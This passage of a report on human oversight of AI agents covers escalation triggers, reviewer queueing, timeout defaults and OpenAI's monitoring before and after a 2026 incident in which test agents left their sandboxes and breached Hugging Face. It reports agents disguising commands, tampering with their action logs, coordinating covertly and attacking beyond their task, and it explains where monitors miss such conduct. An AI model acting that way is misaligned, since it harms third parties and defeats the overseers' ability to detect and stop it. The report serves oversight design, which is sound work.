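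Claude Code and Codex both do what he advises against. Their developers have a reasonable defence, because comparing amounts cannot determine whether "tidy the database" permits deleting a particular table. An agent can also get around an exact rule, deliberately or not, by splitting a large order into smaller ones, so a company would need to add up the agent's orders over a day or a month. Exact rules suit limits that someone can state as a number or a list, and a model's judgment is more useful when the limit depends on what a person meant.

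Scope triggers compare an action with the agent's assignment, so they work only if someone has written down the scope. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists tasks outside an agent's scope as a reason to escalate. Novelty triggers need a record of past behaviour, and they produce many requests in an agent's first weeks, when almost everything is new. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that contact people, adds a trigger for agents that get stuck in a loop or exceed a maximum number of steps. This trigger can save money, and it catches an agent that keeps trying to get past an obstacle.

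Random sampling does not depend on anyone's idea of what a harmful action looks like, which makes it a good way to discover what the other triggers miss. But it is poor at finding rare cases. In the earlier illustration for Codex, about ten harmful actions ran among 100,000 escalations. If a person checked a random 1% of the approvals, the chance of seeing at least one of the ten would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

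The same sample would almost certainly expose a reviewer who approved 1,000 harmful actions. Sampling therefore measures common errors well, but a company worried about rare ones should sample risky types of action more heavily.

### Triggers that the delegating person sets in advance

An agent could decide for itself when to escalate. In *Think Before You Act*, one of the three conditions for escalating is that the agent's own reasoning leaves it unsure whether an action is allowed. But an agent that has misunderstood its task may not see a reason to escalate.

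*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* makes the person who delegates a task responsible for setting its escalation triggers. Before the agent starts, that person writes a "normative agenda", which states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should respect when the rules leave a question open, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. These conditions can include uncertainty, novelty, high stakes and gradual drift over many actions. Software outside the agent can enforce them, for example by pausing the work when a threshold is crossed. Afterwards, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

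Drift is the hardest condition to detect by reviewing single actions. For example, an agent that manages a professor's correspondence might decline a series of meetings over a week, each for a good reason, such as a full slot. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them, and the professor considers supervising students one of her main duties. She would have approved each refusal but objected to the pattern. A trigger that compares the agent's refusal rates for students and for others could bring the pattern to her attention.

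Someone has to think of that comparison first. The philosophers who propose the agenda include the inspections because they accept that nobody can specify everything in advance. The arrangement therefore works best for harms that the company can survive once. Revising the agenda after an irreversible loss is too late, so a broad trigger is a better choice for those cases, even though it produces some needless requests.

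### What an agent's confidence measures

*A2H* states the low-confidence trigger as a formula. The agent contacts a person if

P(next action | current state) < ε

where the left side is the agent's confidence in its next planned action and ε is a threshold that the developer chooses. With ε at 0.9, an agent that is 95% confident goes ahead.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system in which language models act as nurses, physicians and specialists in three tiers. Each model that assesses a case returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a yes-or-no recommendation to escalate. If any model in a tier recommends escalation, or the tier as a whole does, the case can go to the next tier, which may accept it or send it back with comments. The system can also ask for a human clinician.

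Systems often requested human review even when the model reported high confidence. Most of the requests with confidence above 0.90 involved cases rated as high or critical risk. The score measures confidence in the risk assessment, so a model that is 95% confident that a patient is in danger has a strong reason to call a doctor. A rule that escalated only when confidence was below 0.90 would have missed these cases.

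A developer therefore has to say what the confidence is about. An agent may be almost certain that a command will delete the address table, fairly certain that the engineer wants it deleted, and have no idea whether a court has ordered the shop to keep it. One number cannot express all three. A safer rule uses risk and confidence separately:

escalate if risk is high, or if confidence is low

Under this rule, high confidence can never cancel high risk. It can only spare people the questions about low-risk actions.

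The study describes when the system requested help, but not whether each request was justified. In a separate test with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's accuracy on medical triage from 40% to 60%, which suggests that the requests were useful. The pattern might differ for agents that run commands, because this system answers medical safety questions. The models also generate their own confidence scores, so a threshold of 0.90 means little until someone checks how often a model is right when it gives a score of 0.90.

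### Working back from irreversible harm

Plant engineers start from the moment when the consequences begin and work backwards. The same calculation gives an acknowledgment deadline for an alert about an agent:

time to acknowledge = time until harm is irreversible − time to detect − time to investigate − time to stop or undo

Suppose the shop's agent deletes a table at noon, and the only backup will be overwritten 24 hours later. The monitor reports the deletion after one hour, an engineer needs two hours to work out what happened, and restoring the table takes four. That leaves 17 hours for someone to acknowledge the alert (24 − 1 − 2 − 4). If the shop wants time to page a second person when the first does not respond, the first deadline should be about half of those 17 hours.

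The shop has much less time to respond when the agent is copying customer addresses. If the agent sends 2,000 addresses a minute and the shop wants to lose no more than 10,000 of its 40,000, the connection has to be cut within five minutes. If detection takes two minutes, investigation five and disconnection one, the response takes eight minutes even if someone acknowledges the alert immediately, which is three minutes too long. No on-call rota can meet that deadline, so software has to cut the connection first, and a person can then decide whether to restore it. One limit for every alert, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, is simpler to run but would be too long for the copying and needlessly short for the deleted table.

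The company can also gain time by triggering the alert earlier. HSE's principle is to set the alarm level so that the operator has enough time to respond. A tank's alarm, for example, would sound at a lower level of liquid. The shop could raise an alert when the agent first reads the whole address table, before it sends anything. Many agents read whole tables for good reasons, so the earlier trigger would also cause more false alarms.

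Requests for approval need a different calculation, because the action has not happened yet and waiting does not make it less reversible. By waiting, the company loses the benefit the action was meant to bring. Besanson applies the same term, the "reversibility window", to a held purchase order and sets it at 600 seconds in his example. He describes that figure as a choice for the company, its lawyers and the responsible manager. But a €50,000 order that nobody has placed does not become irreversible after ten minutes. It would be better to base the deadline on the date when the supplier's offer expires or the stock runs out.

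### How long requests wait in a queue

A deadline is realistic only if someone is free to answer in time. Besanson estimates this with a standard model of queues, known as M/M/c, which telephone companies have long used to decide how many operators to employ. It has three inputs:

- λ, the average number of escalations that arrive per hour;
- μ, the average number that one reviewer can decide per hour;
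- c, the number of reviewers.

Together they give the utilisation, which is the share of the reviewers' time that the work takes up:

ρ = λ ÷ (c × μ)

If ρ is 1 or more, work arrives at least as fast as the reviewers can do it and the queue grows without limit. If ρ is below 1, the Erlang-C formula gives the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy. With a = λ ÷ μ and B = (aᶜ ÷ c!) ÷ (1 − ρ), that probability is:

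P(wait) = B ÷ (1 + a + a²÷2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹÷(c − 1)! + B)

The average wait, and the share of requests that wait longer than a time t, follow from it:

average wait = P(wait) ÷ (cμ − λ)

share waiting longer than t = P(wait) × e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

Suppose that a company's agents send 100 escalations an hour and a review takes two minutes on average, so each reviewer can decide 30 an hour. Three reviewers can decide only 90, so the backlog grows by ten an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait almost an hour. With four reviewers, the workload a is 3.33 and the share of time each reviewer is busy, ρ, is 0.83. The Erlang C formula then gives a 66% chance that a request has to wait.

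| Reviewers | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Wait over 5 minutes | No decision after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Queue never clears | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually | Nearly all, eventually |
| 4 | 66% | about 2 minutes | 12% | 29% |
| 5 | 33% | about 24 seconds | 0.5% | 11% |

Adding a fifth reviewer cuts the average wait by four-fifths, because queues lengthen sharply as utilisation approaches 1. With four reviewers, the average wait is well below five minutes, yet one request in eight waits longer than that. Besanson compares the average wait with the deadline, but a company should look at the share of requests that miss it.

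The last column adds review time to waiting time. If the decision must be made within five minutes, 29% of requests miss the deadline with four reviewers and 11% with five. Adding more reviewers would never bring this share below about 8%, because some reviews in the model take much longer than two minutes.

The result depends heavily on how long each review takes. If reviewers read more carefully and take three minutes per request, 100 requests an hour need 300 minutes of work, and five reviewers no longer keep up. A manager who sees the queue growing may press them to decide faster, which worsens approval fatigue. The workload is too high by the control-room rule of thumb in any case. Emerson gives 12 alarms an hour as the manageable maximum, while four reviewers would each receive 25 requests an hour and five would each receive 20. Keeping to 12 would take nine reviewers. The comparison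 is rough because deciding a request is a different task from correcting a fault in a plant, but it shows that a short queue is not evidence that reviews are careful.

Besanson concludes that a company must choose its triggers and its staffing together. A broader trigger raises λ, and the wait grows faster than the number of requests. He suggests telling agents about the limits in advance so that they propose fewer actions that need approval. In the example, if requests fell from 100 to 50 an hour, three reviewers could keep the average wait to 27 seconds, almost as short as with five reviewers and the full load. But agents might learn to stay just under a threshold, so the company would have to check that risky actions had become rarer and were not just being adjusted to avoid the trigger.

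### Why bursts break the model

The model assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate, but alarms often do neither. One fault in a plant can set off many alarms almost at once, according to a 2019 article on ISA-18.2 in InTech, a magazine for control engineers. Similarly, if an expired password locks 40 agents out of the shop's database, all 40 may ask for new access within a minute.

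With five reviewers each taking two minutes per request, the last of the 40 requests would wait about 14 minutes for review. The average might still be 100 requests an hour, and under the model only one in 200 requests would wait longer than five minutes at that rate. If requests arrived independently at that average rate, 40 would almost never arrive in one minute.

Review time changes as well. A reviewer who recognises the common cause could answer all 40 requests together, much faster than the model predicts. If nobody recognises it, five people may investigate the same problem separately. Software can help by grouping alerts that share a cause, much as control systems suppress secondary alarms, but an unrelated alert could end up in the group. An attacker who knew about the grouping could time a theft to coincide with a flood of alerts, when operators are likely to miss alarms anyway,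 according to the safety consultancy exida.

Agents can also make a burst of requests worse if they respond to each refusal with a similar proposal, which adds to the queue. In Besanson's design, an agent may make a new plan after a refusal, but an unanswered request ends its run. Ending the run seems harsh for the user, but it stops agents from adding to a queue that reviewers are already failing to clear.

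For these reasons, the model is better at ruling arrangements out than at approving them. A company can trust a prediction that three reviewers will never catch up, but it still has to test a prediction that five are enough against its worst hour, for instance by replaying the alerts from a past outage. Besanson's evaluation uses a simulated purchasing task, so it provides no evidence about how real requests arrive or how long real reviewers take.

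### When nobody answers

Besanson requires the system to deny a request that no one can answer in time. He argues that if silence meant permission, the approval step would disappear exactly when reviewers were overloaded. An attacker could then get an action through by sending enough other requests to keep them busy. He also considers overly slow escalation incompatible with the substance of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. That goes beyond what the article's text requires, but his argument about overload holds without it.

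Other designs pause the agent. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an escalation suspends the agent until the person or system with authority responds, and the definition includes no time limit. AWS lists omitting a time limit as a mistake, because agents can stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. It tells customers to monitor the length of the queue and to set a timeout that either passes the request to a second reviewer or falls back to a "safe default", but it leaves them to work out which default is safe.

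Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims does not do what its message says when the seven-day response deadline passes. The program reports that it is "escalating to manager" but then stops with an error, which in effect denies the claim. A separate step that should alert a manager after 24 hours only writes a line to a log. Cloudflare offers the code as a starting point, and a programmer who copied it unchanged would have a system that does not escalate requests.

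Passing an unanswered request to a manager postpones the choice of what to do without an answer, because the manager may not answer either. The five-plane design also allows "a more-authorized agent" to respond as the higher authority, so an AI system could approve a request that was first sent to a person. For a non-delegable approval, every responder in the chain has to be a person, and the request has to be denied or paused if none of them answers.

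Denial is usually right for actions such as deletion, where waiting costs almost nothing. It can be wrong where the action itself prevents harm. Suppose a security agent finds a stolen password in use at three in the morning and asks for permission to lock the account. If nobody answers and the system denies the request, the thief keeps working until breakfast. One way to choose is to compare the expected losses. If p is the probability that the action is a mistake, denial is the better default when:

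p × loss from a mistaken action > (1 − p) × loss from not acting

If locking the wrong account costs the shop £200 in lost work and leaving a thief logged in costs £50,000, letting the action proceed is better unless the agent is wrong more than 99.6% of the time. For the address table, a mistaken deletion might cost £500,000 and keeping an unused table £5 in storage, so denying the deletion is better if the chance that it is a mistake is above about 1 in 100,000. The figures are guesses, but the two costs in each case differ so much that better estimates would not change either answer.

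A default of "proceed" still needs limits because of the overload problem. The company can restrict it to a short list of protective actions that are easy to undo, such as locking an account for an hour, and can cap how many run without an answer. Otherwise, someone who fooled the agent could lock out the whole staff overnight.

Pausing an agent in the middle of a task can do damage. If the shop's agent has moved half of the orders to a new database and stops to ask about the rest, customers may see incomplete records, and the old database may stay locked until someone replies. A late approval is also risky because the facts may have changed while the agent waited. A table that nobody used on Friday may be in use by Monday. The software should therefore repeat its checks before it acts on a late approval, just as Besanson requires it to do when a reviewer modifies an action.

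The simplest way to avoid half-finished work is for the agent to ask earlier. It can prepare and test both the new database and a way to return to the old one, then request approval before it moves the first order, so that a denial leaves the shop as it was.

If no one responds to an alert, the agent keeps running, so a company that wants a safe default has to build one, such as a rule that suspends the agent when the acknowledgment deadline passes. The suspension can be partial: cutting the agent's outside connections would stop it from copying the addresses but let it finish a database change that would be dangerous to interrupt.

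## OpenAI's monitoring alerts before and after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's security software had alerted staff to suspicious activity by agents taking the same test. Staff investigated, found that the agents were misusing an internal service, and let the test continue. Since August, OpenAI has expected staff to pause the agents after any alert of the most serious kind, unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also sends alerts to customers who use its newest models, but leaves it to the customers to arrange for someone to read the alerts.

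### The monitor for OpenAI's own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was an AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that read the full record of a session, including everything the agent saw, every command it ran, and its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the uncovered traffic came from unusual or local setups.

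The monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and rated the severity of any problem. People then looked at the more serious cases. Because these reviews came after the session, they couldn't prevent anything the agent did during it. According to IT Brief Australia, a faster monitor would be more useful for security and might eventually check actions before they run.

The monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions over five months. No real session reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden goal of its own. About 1,000 reached moderate severity, many because staff had provoked bad behaviour as a test. OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed these cases.

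A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully. OpenAI's examples of what the monitor found included agents that encoded commands to disguise them, called other copies of themselves to get around a restriction, and tried to upload files to the public internet.

The lack of top-level alerts could mean that no agent schemed, or that the monitor failed to recognise scheming. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately, and others they had missed. But employees mostly report behaviour that is easy to notice, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitor finds behaviour that an agent tries to hide. OpenAI ran several monitors over each session, including older models, to reduce the risk that a monitor would share the agents' flaws.

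People reviewed the moderate alerts, but the monitor selected which sessions they saw. Even if there were only ten million sessions, 1,000 reviews would cover one in 10,000. For most of the others, a low rating from the monitor had much the same effect as clearing an alert, because no person then reviewed the session.

### Four warnings about agents in training and tests

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through a particular weakness. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, says the agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. They could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, and they also used it to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not intended.

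Staff had four chances to notice that something was wrong, three before the attack on Hugging Face and one after it.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | Investigated, then advised that the test did not need to stop |
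| 5 July | An outage, then signs that agents had taken control of Artifactory | Took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory's internal accounts | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert after detecting a port sweep inside the research environment. Attackers often begin with a port sweep, which searches many machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

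The alert worked as intended. It reached people, and they identified its cause. They had the main facts but made the wrong decision. The report does not explain their reasoning, but an agent that scans a network may look less alarming in a test where agents are supposed to attack software. The report also doesn't say who received the advice or whether anyone formally closed the alert, but in practice the advice cleared it.

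The agents kept their access and used it heavily until Artifactory failed late on 4 July. The next day another alert led responders to an unauthorised user account, unauthorised software extensions and other signs that agents had gained administrator powers. This time OpenAI acted within hours, taking the service offline, withdrawing the agents' credentials and blocking the weakness they had used. On 6 July it also reported the weakness to Artifactory's maker.

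OpenAI treated this as a software fault and repaired it. But the agents still had the same impossible tasks and reasons to look for another route, and by 8 July they were back on the internet. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although staff investigating on 27 June had already connected it to the test. If that finding had been attached to the July incident, the leaders would have had reason to examine what the agents were trying to do, as well as the software the agents had broken.

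The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the report mentions no alert between 5 and 19 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, while investigating the 19 July alert.

The alert on 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. At first nothing linked the alert to a particular test, so the responders may not have known what to stop. By 14:43, agents had stolen credentials and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud store, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59, agents had full control of one of the underlying machines.

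OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on how far it was at fault. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter article about the same findings, says they "should have". The article's list of causes includes weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated early warnings.

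### The monitors that were switched off

OpenAI had applied its chain-of-thought monitors to many training runs of its most advanced models and to most internal use of coding agents, but not to the tests involved in the attack. The five months of figures published in March therefore did not cover agents in ExploitGym. The security tool that raised alerts monitored networks and accounts, so it could detect a port sweep but not an agent's plan to carry one out.

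OpenAI had also switched off other safeguards its products use, including classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. It did this because a test can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to attack. Auto-review was also absent. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, OpenAI later found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company examined.

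Measuring a model's full ability is a reason to switch off software that blocks its actions, but not a monitor that only reads the record and alerts a person. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) similarly says that monitoring had focused on the work the company considered riskiest.

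OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also requires monitoring whenever models in its newer Astra class use tools for any other purpose. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

In the new system, classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's reasoning, its actions and the sequence of events. If the investigators conclude that the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. AI systems decide which concerns never reach a person, as with the monitor described in March.

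### Would the new monitor have given enough warning?

OpenAI claims its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the alert would have arrived before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents had been on the internet for two days and had been exchanging messages for about a day and a half.

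The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it already understood. During its investigation, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the current monitor includes those improvements, it would naturally do well on the same records. OpenAI did not say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised in the same period.

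The only outside investigators with access to the agents' records did not test the claim about the page, so their report neither confirms nor contradicts it. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days working at OpenAI. The agreed scope covered how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication.

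The investigators found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined in anyway. At least 20% of the agents in the records showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in some places by making one command look like another. The investigators saw only small tests of this technique. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their chain of thought, so a monitor that read it would have had better evidence than one that read only commands.

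Other agents may reveal less in their reasoning. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites research, including work at Anthropic, showing that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real motives. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI designs its training to make deceptive reasoning less likely.

A page on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, far earlier than the new monitor's page would have, but the people who investigated it let the test continue. The extra warning therefore matters less than what OpenAI now expects people to do when they receive one.

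### The 30-minute rule

Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false.

Accounts differ on how strictly staff must respond to an alert. Forlini reports that the procedures call for staff to "immediately pause" the training run or test. OpenAI's technical report says that responders who receive a page "have the option to end the relevant experiments" and are "expected to pause the relevant activity" if they can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In both accounts, people carry out the pause.

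In August, OpenAI said it was still working on a system that would end tests when staff did not respond to a page "within a short period of time". It described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as an end goal. Until the first system exists, the agents keep running if nobody responds. The previous section argued against that default for dangerous actions. OpenAI has not specified a separate deadline for acknowledging a page.

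On 27 June, the agents kept running because staff saw no need to stop them, but the new rule requires staff to have a conclusive reason to let agents continue. If the rule had applied then, the responders would probably have had to pause the test, because their investigation showed that the activity was real.

"Probably" is needed because OpenAI does not define a false positive. An alert about a port sweep could be false because no sweep took place, or because the sweep was a harmless part of a hacking test. Under the second meaning, the June responders could have reached the same decision. It's also unclear whether a port sweep would have counted as a severe alert, since the published rule is about chain-of-thought monitors and the June alert came from a different tool. OpenAI was still writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, with a response for each level of severity. One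 example it named, unauthorised coordination between agents, would cover the message board.

The rule also doesn't fully settle who may clear an alert. It gives the decision to the safety, security and research teams together, so an AI system may not make it alone, but it doesn't specify whether all three teams must agree. Researchers often want their own experiment to finish, which gives them a reason to call an alert false. Separation of duties would require someone without a stake in the run to decide whether the alert is false. In its plan, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it.

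### Half an hour in a fast attack

The agents' speed gives some idea of what the rule can and can't prevent. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board in roughly five days, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Five days contain 240 half hours:

70,000 ÷ 240 ≈ 290 messages and files per half hour

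A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need 48 minutes to read what the agents wrote in 30. That person would have fallen further behind on 11 July, when activity peaked. Each agent also has its own record of reasoning and commands, and many of these records run to millions of tokens. One million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a record of that length, and would finish about 1% of it in half an hour.

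Responders will therefore depend on AI summaries. Wijk and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse about 1,300 records, and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. A responder with 30 minutes might dismiss a real alert after reading a similar summary.

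The outside investigators spent six days on the incident and still warned that they had probably missed errors in the AI analysis. Few responders could honestly claim certainty about a similar case after half an hour, so the word "conclusively" in the rule should usually lead to a pause. Frequent pauses would be disruptive, and staff who saw many false alarms might begin to accept weaker proof. The earlier monitor produced no top-level alerts from real work in five months, so pages might be rare enough to avoid this, but the new system covers much more activity and may page people more often.

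Even a perfect response under the rule would have been too late to stop the first theft on 11 July. OpenAI's timeline gives the main steps in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:35 | Agents upload a file designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets |
| 04:38 | A server reveals the first secrets |
| 05:04 | Agents post working credentials on their message board |
| 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |

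If the monitor had flagged the upload at once, staff would have received the page at 05:05, a minute after the agents shared the credentials. Even if OpenAI had then used all the time the rule allows, the pause would have come by 05:35. That was ten and a half hours before the first command on Hugging Face's servers, and before the agents spread from one server to several groups of machines. The credentials would have remained valid, so someone at OpenAI would also have had to warn Hugging Face quickly.

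The rule would have made a clearer difference on 19 July. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes that responders could have worked out which tests to pause. OpenAI is building tools to find and stop tests across the company by type of task or agent, which would let staff pause a group of tests while they look for the source.

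Thirty minutes is therefore short enough for an attack that develops over hours or days, but too long for the theft of a password, which took three minutes. Only software that blocks the action or stops the agent could respond to the theft in time.

### Automatic stops in OpenAI's products

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the Astra models would have a monitor that automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. Four days earlier, the company had restarted its largest training run, which it had paused while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI published its descriptions of the 30-minute rule in August, before it paused work on its most capable models again in late September.

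The product monitor can stop an agent before a person decides whether the alert was justified, whereas agents inside OpenAI keep running while people investigate a severe alert. In July, OpenAI had described a similar monitor for long sessions, which could pause the agent and let the user resume the work after a false alarm.

How much the monitor can do depends on how a customer reaches the model. Some customers use finished products, ChatGPT and Codex. Developers who build their own software use an API, which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI's two main APIs for this are Responses and Chat Completions.

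| Use of an Astra model | Does the monitor read it? | Does it stop the agent? | Can the conversation continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, after the user reviews the findings |
| Responses API, where OpenAI can track the conversation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Responses API, where it can't | Yes | No, it can only send an alert | It never stopped |
| Chat Completions API | No | No | It never stopped |

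OpenAI can track a Responses API conversation if the developer uses stored reasoning, a continuous connection called a WebSocket, or OpenAI's method of shortening long conversations. A developer who uses none of these may therefore receive an alert about an agent that is still running. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping.

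The monitor works alongside the agent and doesn't check each action beforehand. If the online shop's agent starts copying customer addresses, the monitor may stop it only after it has copied some or all of them. Stopping the conversation does not undo earlier actions. The guide tells developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

When the monitor blocks an API request, the shop's program receives an error with the code "misalignment_policy_violation". The program should then stop acting in that conversation, keep the relevant records and show the problem to the user or operator. It should not automatically retry the blocked task. The guide says there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, an article for users, is firmer and says an API conversation can't be resumed.

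People who use ChatGPT or Codex have more choice. They can open the monitor's findings, compare them with what they asked for and, in some cases, let the agent continue. The monitor stays on and may stop the agent again. Other conversations end permanently, for example on a mobile phone or where a customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data. In these cases, OpenAI can't give a detailed explanation and recommends that the user check the work already done.

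The article advises users to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. Like the 30-minute rule, this advice requires a justification for continuing. It is also easy to follow, because the agent stays stopped if the user does nothing. However, as with approval requests, the decision may belong to the person who most wants the task finished.

### Proof of delivery is not acknowledgment

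Companies can also collect alerts from all their agents in one place through a webhook, an automatic message from OpenAI's servers to the customer's server. One type of webhook covers API projects and another covers company accounts for ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's guide sets out what happens when an API alert arrives:

1. OpenAI's server sends a message that contains an identification number for the alert but none of the details.
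2. The customer's server checks the message's digital signature to confirm that it came from OpenAI.
3. The customer's server replies that it has received the message, which the guide calls acknowledging the webhook.
4. The customer's software uses the number to request the alert itself.

At the third step, the software has acknowledged an alert but has not yet identified what it concerns. The reply proves only that the message was delivered, whereas acknowledgment in a paging service such as PagerDuty means that a person has seen the alert and taken responsibility for it.

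Counting a server's confirmation of delivery as a person's response could hide a serious failure. Suppose the shop's agent triggers an alert at three in the morning. The server confirms delivery in less than a second and adds the alert to a list that nobody reads until nine. A report that counted the server's reply would show an almost instant response, even though nobody saw the alert for six hours. If the agent was using the Responses API without the features needed for automatic stopping, it could have kept running that whole time.

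To avoid this, the shop would have to connect the webhook to a paging service, record acknowledgment only when a named person responds, set its own deadline, and decide what happens if nobody responds in time. The user article suggests some of this work, such as routing alerts to the right team and giving someone a screen for reviewing the agent's actions, but it doesn't set a deadline for the review or require a person to acknowledge the alert.

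### Clearing a customer alert

The details the shop retrieves help it find the conversation but may not explain what went wrong. They include the ID numbers of the affected request and response, a broad category of concern, and a field that shows whether OpenAI registered a block. A positive value in that field does not confirm that the agent stopped. The reason field may be blank, and any reason given only describes a category. Someone at the shop still has to check its own records to find out what the agent did.

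Neither the developer guide nor the user article describes a way to mark an alert as acknowledged, dismissed or resolved. Neither mentions a field for the human reviewer's name or the reason for their decision. The closest thing to clearing an alert is choosing to let a paused conversation continue in ChatGPT or Codex, but it is unclear from the published instructions whether this changes the status of the alert sent to the company.

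API customers can't restart the stopped conversation, even by dismissing the alert, but they can give the same task to an agent in a new conversation. OpenAI tells them not to repeat the blocked work automatically and to have the responsible user or operator compare the agent's actions with what that person wanted. These instructions don't describe any technical check that a person made the comparison, so a customer could have another AI system read the alert, declare it false and start the task again.

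OpenAI warns that its alerts do not provide a complete audit history, and a request for an old alert can fail because the record is missing, incomplete or inaccessible to that account. A customer that wants to know later who cleared an alert and why has to keep its own protected log, as it would for approvals.

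## Code review and security operations: whether an AI system's sign-off counts

OpenAI leaves its customers to decide whether another AI system may read an alert and declare it false. Programmers and security analysts already face similar decisions. Changes to shared code usually need someone's approval. Since September 2026, an AI reviewer on GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code, has been able to give an approval that counts. Security teams receive more alerts than they can read, and AI systems can decide which ones reach a person.

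### Separation of duties in a security catalogue

Separation of duties is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the United States standards agency. It requires an organisation to document which duties must belong to different people and to set access permissions that enforce the division. NIST intends this to make it harder for someone to abuse legitimate access without an accomplice. For example, staff who manage access permissions should not also manage the audits, because they could grant themselves access and then hide the evidence.

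AC-5 lets the organisation choose which duties to divide among "different individuals or roles" and does not mention AI. The next control, which limits users to the access they need, explicitly covers software acting on a user's behalf. A company could therefore give a reviewer agent its own role and claim to satisfy AC-5. It is less clear whether that would achieve NIST's aim, because two copies of a model can make the same mistake without any contact, while two employees would have to agree to cheat.

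### Whose approval counts on GitHub

Code review applies the same principle to software. An engineer who wants to change the online shop's website edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Another programmer reads the changes and can comment, approve or ask for corrections. The repository, the project's store of code, can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges.

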